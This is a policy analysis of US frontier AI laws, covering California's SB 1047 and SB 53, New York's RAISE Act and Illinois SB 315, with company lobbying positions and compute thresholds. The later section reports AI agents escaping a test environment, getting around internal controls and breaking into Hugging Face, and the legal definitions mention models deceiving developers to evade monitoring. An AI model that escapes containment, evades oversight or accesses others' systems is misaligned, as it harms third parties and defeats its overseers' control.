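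Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a safety and security protocol (SSP) but decide its content themselves. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the SSP in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share liability even if someone else had misused its model.

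Dempsey defended this unusual liability by contrasting AI with a laptop. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But an AI system can in principle be trained to refuse to help, so its developer has a duty to investigate how people might misuse it and take reasonable precautions.

This was a substantial concession, but it relied on liability to prevent disasters. Liability deters the worst outcomes least, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets and may give less weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, according to The Nation (2024). A researcher at a leading company told the magazine that colleagues working on safety seemed broadly to support the bill and were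 annoyed with Anthropic's letter.

### What Anthropic got

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill.

| Subject | Anthropic's request in July | Bill after the August amendments |
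|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Start at 10^26 operations and $100 million; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Same starting figures; the agency could revise the definition |
| Fine-tuned models | Count as new above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Kept 3 × 10^25 operations and added a minimum cost of $10 million |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
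| Enforcement before harm | Only for failures to publish or follow an SSP, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions to enforce the whole bill |
| Content of the SSP | Leave it to the company | Non-binding state guidance, but compulsory audits under binding state requirements |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Take the quality of the SSP into account | Adopted |
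| Criminal penalties | Remove them, including references to perjury | Replaced with civil penalties |
| Checks on cloud customers | Remove them as a duplicate of federal rules | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Still within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Limit them to direct employees and to problems with the SSP | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view |
| Uniform pricing | Remove the requirement | Not among Anthropic's remaining complaints |

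The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would have had no immediate effect. When chips rented for $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the minimum would have exempted a model only if rents fell below about 48 cents an hour.

Anthropic's larger concern was that auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague language on reasonable care, under requirements set by the Government Operations Agency. This could have revived the prescriptive regulation that Anthropic had tried to remove. Anthropic's best understanding was that the bill would not do this, but it thought the text was ambiguous.

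The trade associations were less satisfied with the amendments. In a letter for the opposing coalition, CCIA (2024) acknowledged changes to the perjury penalty and the timing of training requirements, but said most of its main concerns remained, especially developers' liability.

### Two readings of Anthropic's August letter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the August letter. He told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

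There is a good case for reading the letter as support. Anthropic considered the burden feasible for companies like itself and the remaining problems manageable if the state was careful. It listed the requirement to adopt a safety and security protocol and be honest about it as a major improvement with very little downside, and it thought the liability rule would encourage companies to make their protocols effective. Amodei also disputed the main argument for waiting. He agreed that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

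The letter can also be read as close to neutral. It has no label such as "support", and Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He listed pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision, then set out principles for regulation that would apply whether or not the bill became law. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who he thought had underestimated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens until very late. Newsom could have used several points in the letter to justify a veto.

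The first reading fits the wording better, because Anthropic gave a favourable overall judgement. But the company did not endorse the bill. This broke no commitment, because Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature adopted all its changes, and the legislature had not.

Anthropic was clearer about the threshold. Amodei wrote that people had debated the thresholds at length, but that the bill clearly focused on models requiring substantial resources. It would affect Anthropic and other large developers and largely exempt smaller ones. He did not ask for a different number or measure.

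### OpenAI's opposition and Wiener's reply

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, marked the letter "oppose" and sent copies to Newsom and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them.

Kwon's main argument was about national security. Federal agencies have the expertise on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats the bill dealt with, and he argued that the country would be less well protected if states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists. Anthropic partly answered this in its letter to Newsom, writing that the federal AI Safety Institute was likely to issue guidance on national security risks, which California could use in its own regulations without building up the same expertise.

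Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she cited Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal systems in Europe. That example supports her concern about companies withholding models, but not Kwon's concern about people and businesses moving away.

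In his letter, Kwon did not mention 10^26 operations, $100 million or any other part of the definition of a covered model. He objected to California regulating frontier models at all, so his argument would have applied equally to a bill with a capability threshold. He thought states should focus on issues such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the construction of data centres. The letter therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have accepted the same threshold in a federal law.

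Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned SSPs and the Board of Frontier Models only to object that state bodies would be responsible for them. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the issue, but he did not expect it to. He argued that Congress had passed no major technology legislation for decades apart from the TikTok law. He added that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they were based. According to The Markup, he told start-up founders at Y Combinator in July that he had heard the same warning about companies leaving when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that they had stayed.

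The federal measures that Kwon cited were a weak alternative. OpenAI had endorsed three bills in Congress that, as Kwon described them, would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research resources, and train workers and students. None of these aims involves safety duties for developers. Kwon also cited Biden's executive order, which required large developers to report their safety tests. But Wiener had pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so five months after Kwon's letter.

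### Elon Musk

Musk, who founded xAI, supported the bill on 26 August. He posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, and compared AI with other products that the government regulates because they could endanger the public. This was his personal view, and he did not discuss the threshold. His support was consistent with an open letter he had signed in March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

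Musk supported the bill even though it could have burdened his own company. Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations, so the bill might well have covered the model. But Musk gave his support in a social media post, which committed xAI to less than a formal letter would have.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom had been cautious about the bill for months. In May, before the letters from Meta, Google and OpenAI, he warned an audience in San Francisco against overregulating AI and chasing "the shiny object". After the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the technology industry's influence in a press release from the California State Senate. Newsom's earlier remarks suggest that the companies' letters did not cause his doubts, although trade associations had been lobbying against the bill since the spring.

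In his 29 September message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also accepted that developers should have to adopt safety protocols and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

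Newsom objected to the way the bill chose which models to regulate. He described the key question as whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill too strict on large models, since its standards would apply even when a large system performed only basic functions. The bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

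Newsom wanted an approach based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on new legislation. He did not propose another threshold.

Newsom's complaint was closer to the trade associations' arguments than to those in OpenAI's or Anthropic's letters. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected in June, on behalf of a coalition of associations, that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. In OpenAI's letter, Kwon did not mention regulating by cost and computation. In Anthropic's, sent less than six weeks before the veto, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's thresholds focused on the large developers.

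## California's SB 53, signed in 2025

SB 53 kept the compute threshold of the bill that Newsom had vetoed but dropped most of that bill's duties. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must now publish basic information about them and report serious incidents to the state. Those with high revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI asked California to accept other arrangements instead, and no frontier developer registered opposition.

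### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It also recommended more openness from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

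The group did not think any single threshold would be adequate. It pointed to the EU, which supplements its 10^25 presumption with other criteria and a scientific panel. The group also wanted a way to update the thresholds and replace the metrics, whichever metrics legislators chose.

It was more critical of tests based on company size. Such a test could miss small developers like DeepSeek, which can build influential and potentially risky models, and could include large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

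SB 53 combines a revenue test with a compute threshold, so a bank with billions in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. However, a small company with a very large model has lighter duties than a high-revenue one, and a company whose dangerous model falls below the compute threshold has none. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

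### Who the law covers

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started training one intending to use that much compute, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

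Under the revenue test, a developer that earned $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would therefore take on the heavier duties only in 2028. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a start-up with no revenue would have the heavier duties if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled it. The lighter tier probably contains few companies, mostly ones spending investors' money. A single training run of 10^26 operations, at the $139 million estimated earlier, would cost such a developer at least 28 per cent of its annual revenue.

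The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so the law applies. The statute has no provision on synthetic data, so if the 3 × 10^25 had gone into generating training data instead, it might not count in California, though it would under the EU's method.

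Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thought the statute seemed to require companies that build on someone else's open model to add the original developer's compute to their own. That could make Airbnb a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check the total. If the original compute does not count, companies that build products on strong open models could avoid the law altogether. Curl suggested counting all the compute but exempting companies without a substantial business in AI development.

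He raised a similar problem with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may be nearly as capable but use far less compute, and the statute does not clearly count the larger model's compute toward the small model's total.

### Duties in each tier

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
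| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Models in internal use | No regular reports | Summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Office within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
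| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None about compliance with the framework either |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None specified for breaches of the duties above | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, secures model weights and manages risks from its internal use of models. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company could meet this requirement with a weak framework, as long as it described its approach to every subject and then followed it.

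The $1 million fine applies only to large frontier developers, though some summaries of the law omit this. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face the fine. It could still face a private lawsuit if it retaliated against a whistleblower.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

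SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the term suggests. Loss of control and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that escaped from a test and stole another company's data without injuring anyone might not qualify.

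### How the bill narrowed

The Senate unanimously passed an early version of SB 53 before Senator Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025. The 8 July text defined "large developer" solely by a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Attorney General redefine the term from 2027. At a hearing that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly outside audits from 2030 and, to protect start-ups, a revenue test of $100 million. It also asked developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

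Most of the later changes favoured developers. The table compares the earlier versions with the signed law. Its information on the 5 September amendments comes from the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | Versions of July and August 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | None at first, then $100 million | $500 million for the heavier duties |
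| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the definitions | The Attorney General, by regulation | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or $1 billion |
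| Reportable loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |

The only change in the table that made the law stricter was the cut from 100 deaths or injuries to 50. The change to the models covered matters because a large developer that distils a frontier model into a smaller one using 2 × 10^25 operations does not clearly have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model, even if the two perform almost equally well.

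The Attorney General's power was also limited. Under the July text, he could have kept the definition up to date for the leading companies by changing the compute figure or replacing it with another measure. Without a new law, however, he could not have extended it to developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier, even if they were dangerous.

The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions and must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Department could recommend criteria based on capabilities, since more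 efficient training may reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

The Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the main amendments, and the committee's register lists it as a supporter. Its position was clearer than in Amodei's letter on SB 1047, which did not ask Newsom to sign that bill.

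In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point", but said there was always a risk that it would not cover some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power the legislature had just removed from the Attorney General. Anthropic supported the bill anyway, which suggests it considered the publication duties valuable even with a fixed threshold.

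In 2024, Anthropic wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it. By 2025, it was worried that the law would miss some models. Its support letter to the legislature, as the committee printed it, did not include its comment on the threshold or its other two suggestions, and said only that no major law is perfect.

Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that competition might push a company to cut back on its testing and disclosure, even though the leading developers already published safety frameworks. A legal duty would reduce that temptation by applying to all of them. This is a reasonable argument, though it also shows that Anthropic had to change little, because it already did most of what the bill required.

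Many of Anthropic's 2024 requests reappear in the law:

- Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047.
- Companies decide the content of their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them for failing to publish or follow them.
- There is no new regulator, no criminal penalty, no duty on cloud providers to check their customers and no rule on uniform prices.
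- The whistleblower section covers employees but not contractors.

SB 53 omits the liability rule in Anthropic's proposal that would have taken the quality of a company's framework into account. That rule was meant to make companies write good frameworks. SB 53 also does not give the state power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk, a power Anthropic had accepted in 2024.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic caused. Trade associations also wanted lighter enforcement, and the working group had recommended transparency. The July text already included the 15-day limit, two months before Anthropic endorsed the bill.

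### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI did not register a position on SB 53. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models.

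Lehane repeated OpenAI's 2024 argument that states could not match federal agencies' national security expertise, and argued that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors. He asked California to exempt smaller developers and warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a state law that critics blame for delaying construction. He did not name SB 53 or mention its compute threshold.

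OpenAI's proposal would have made the law considerably weaker. The agreement with CAISI was voluntary, so OpenAI could have abandoned it later. The Code is more demanding, but the EU's AI Office supervises it, and California could not have enforced it. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code relies more on reports to the regulator.

The signed law gives OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law. The provision does not replace the duty to publish a framework. It covers only federal rules, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety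 law?* gives the EU AI Act as an example of a standard California would accept.

Meta was friendlier towards SB 53 than it had been towards SB 1047. In September 2025 a spokesman called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, though he saw areas for improvement. Meta did not register support, and a remark to the press commits a company to very little. The remark also leaves unclear whether Meta accepted the 10^26 threshold.

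Google did not register a position either. According to Brookings, neither Google nor OpenAI opposed the law, but both emphasised that federal law should override state rules. That description understates how much OpenAI wanted to change the bill.

### The trade associations

The main organised opponents were industry associations. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association all opposed the bill outright. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to spend time and money preparing for "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

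The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA registered as "oppose unless amended". In a joint letter, they objected to the revenue test and quoted the working group's warning that small companies such as DeepSeek can build risky models. They did not ask for a higher compute threshold.

The associations were right about the working group's advice, but DeepSeek was a poor example. Public estimates put its models of the time well below 10^26 operations, so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under the law. The letter also said the bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking the lighter duties for developers with less. Extending the heavier duties to smaller developers would have placed no new burden on the associations' largest members and might have increased the burden on their competitors.

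They also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, more flexibility in the 15-day reporting limit, better protection for trade secrets, and no responsibility for models that outsiders had substantially modified. They described the $1 million fine as a penalty for "a possible paperwork error". The law sets $1 million as the maximum and ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the full amount for a trivial mistake.

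### Frameworks and the first alleged breach

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their voluntary safety plans as separate documents.

The first prominent allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have used them.

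OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project's reading is plausible, and OpenAI had an interest in how the ambiguous rule was read, since it explained the rule while releasing a product. But the ambiguity also makes a violation difficult to prove. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's own text required.

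OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework may make such disputes less likely. If it is now the framework OpenAI must legally follow, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would not necessarily violate SB 53. Large developers can also revise their frameworks, even to weaken a commitment, as long as they publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

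OpenAI's global affairs team called for a stricter SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the team wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around internal controls.

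These amendments would fill a gap, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The July 2025 text would have covered loss of control that caused financial damage, which might have made the attack easier to classify as reportable. OpenAI's proposal, as reported, did not change the compute threshold.

Engadget called the request a reversal and said that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. The better comparison is Lehane's 2025 letter, which asked California to accept outside arrangements in place of its own rules. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors, and might show regulators and investors that it was taking safety seriously after the attack. Those motives are compatible with sincere concern about safety,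 and the proposed duties would also have applied to OpenAI.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and misled the public about its controls. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

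OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The claims reported in the news rest on older, more general laws rather than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explained that Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. SB 53's transparency chapter would have been a weak basis for that request because it provides only for civil penalties and sets no standard for safe testing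 beyond what a company puts in its framework.

The unfair competition claim carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the total under either law would depend on how many violations a court found.

### The review of the definitions

The California Department of Technology accepted comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish the responses with the senders' names. Any submissions from developers could show their views on the 10^26 threshold more directly than the 2025 letters, most of which did not discuss it.

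The Department had not filed any recommendations by early August, when the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* still listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports that combine and anonymise critical safety incidents, so they may show how often developers reported incidents without identifying the companies.

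## New York, Illinois and the proposals for a single federal law

New York and Illinois now use the same two tests as California's SB 53. A model must exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the companies have disagreed about whether a federal law should override the state ones. OpenAI has changed its position most. In 2025 it wanted relief from state AI laws, but by September 2026 it was encouraging states to pass more of them until Congress acted.

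### How New York's trigger changed

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, it set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Smaller models could also qualify if a developer had distilled them from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. According to JD Supra, the act imposed duties only on developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

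The total-spending test mattered for distilled models but not for ordinary frontier models, each of which already cost more than $100 million. At the $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-eighth of the main threshold. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have met the model test but not the spending test. The distillation clause would therefore have covered the smaller models of companies that were already spending heavily, and few others.

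Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who introduced them in a separate bill in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with SB 53's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* sets out the final definitions, which match California's two tiers.

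The change from spending to revenue helps companies that train models with investors' money. A developer that spent $300 million training a frontier model but had annual revenue of only $50 million would have had all the duties in the original act. Under the final version it has only the lighter ones.

The amendment also deleted the distillation clause. CSIS suggests legislators did this because they realised the clause would miss small, powerful models built with other techniques. But deleting it leaves distilled models uncovered too, unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves, so the wish to match California is a simpler explanation.

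| Measure | Which models | Which developers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Safety duties |
| RAISE Act, final text | More than 10^26 operations | All; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety duties |
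| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | All; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety duties and yearly audits |
| Illinois SB 3444 (liability bill) | More than 10^26 operations, or over $100 million in compute | Any developer of such a model | Protection from liability, on conditions |

Based on Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS expects the final New York test to cover only xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably too short. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, which uses the same test, so it seems to expect that law to cover it.

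### Developers' positions on the RAISE Act

Trade associations led the opposition in 2025, as they had in California. They included CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta; Tech:NYC, which represents the same three companies and Microsoft; and the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs. The associations' opposition is not good evidence of their members' views on the compute threshold.

Anthropic took no official position at first. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised the bill on X in June 2025 as too broad. He worried that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, replied that he had designed it to exclude small companies.

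Gounardes was right about who was covered, since the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Clark had a better point about the fines, because a $10 million penalty could matter to a developer with high costs and little revenue. The amendment later reduced the maximum to $1 million. Meeting Clark's objection did not require changing the compute threshold.

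OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act when Hochul signed it, but still asked for federal legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane listed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws the company had supported. That description is generous for SB 53, given his August 2025 letter to Newsom.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes state AI regulation. In November 2025 it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, but his spending suggests that the company's leaders may not have been in full agreement on its later endorsement of RAISE.

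### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word, including how they count training compute and affiliates' revenue.

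The duties go further than California's in several ways:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days.
- Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state, which names their main owners, and share the cost of administering the act.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.
- Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

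The disclosure requirement starts on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire auditors start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive unredacted versions of the published documents and any other reasonably necessary material. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

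*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) presents the yearly audit as the main way Illinois goes beyond the other two states. New York appears not to require audits. Both CSIS and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the state dropped the requirement from its law, although WTTW News reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first qualifies.

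The trade association TechNet objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is a fair description of AI auditing today, although the 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, pointed out the opposite weakness, that a company could pass the audit with a framework that left its models dangerous, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The audit's narrow scope may also explain why developers accepted the requirement. The audits in SB 1047, to which Anthropic had objected, would have checked compliance with the whole bill.

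OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic claimed to have been the first AI company to support the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, and it sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. In April 2026 its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could also lead by adopting aligned frameworks. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that industry lobbyists were urging legislators to build a "de facto" national standard in this way.

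WTTW News names no other developers among the supporters. Its coverage of the hearings, like Schweikert's, is about audits, risks and the lack of a federal law, and mentions no dispute over the 10^26 threshold.

### The Illinois liability bill

Earlier in the same session, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed different bills. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, would have limited developers' liability for disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations or had a compute cost above $100 million.

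SB 3444 required a model to pass only one of its two tests, so its definition was broader than SB 1047's, which required both. At the prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so a model could qualify on cost without reaching 10^26. At $3 an hour, the same money buys 4.8 × 10^25. SB 3444's broader definition would have offered protection to more developers, whereas in most frontier AI laws a broad definition burdens more of them.

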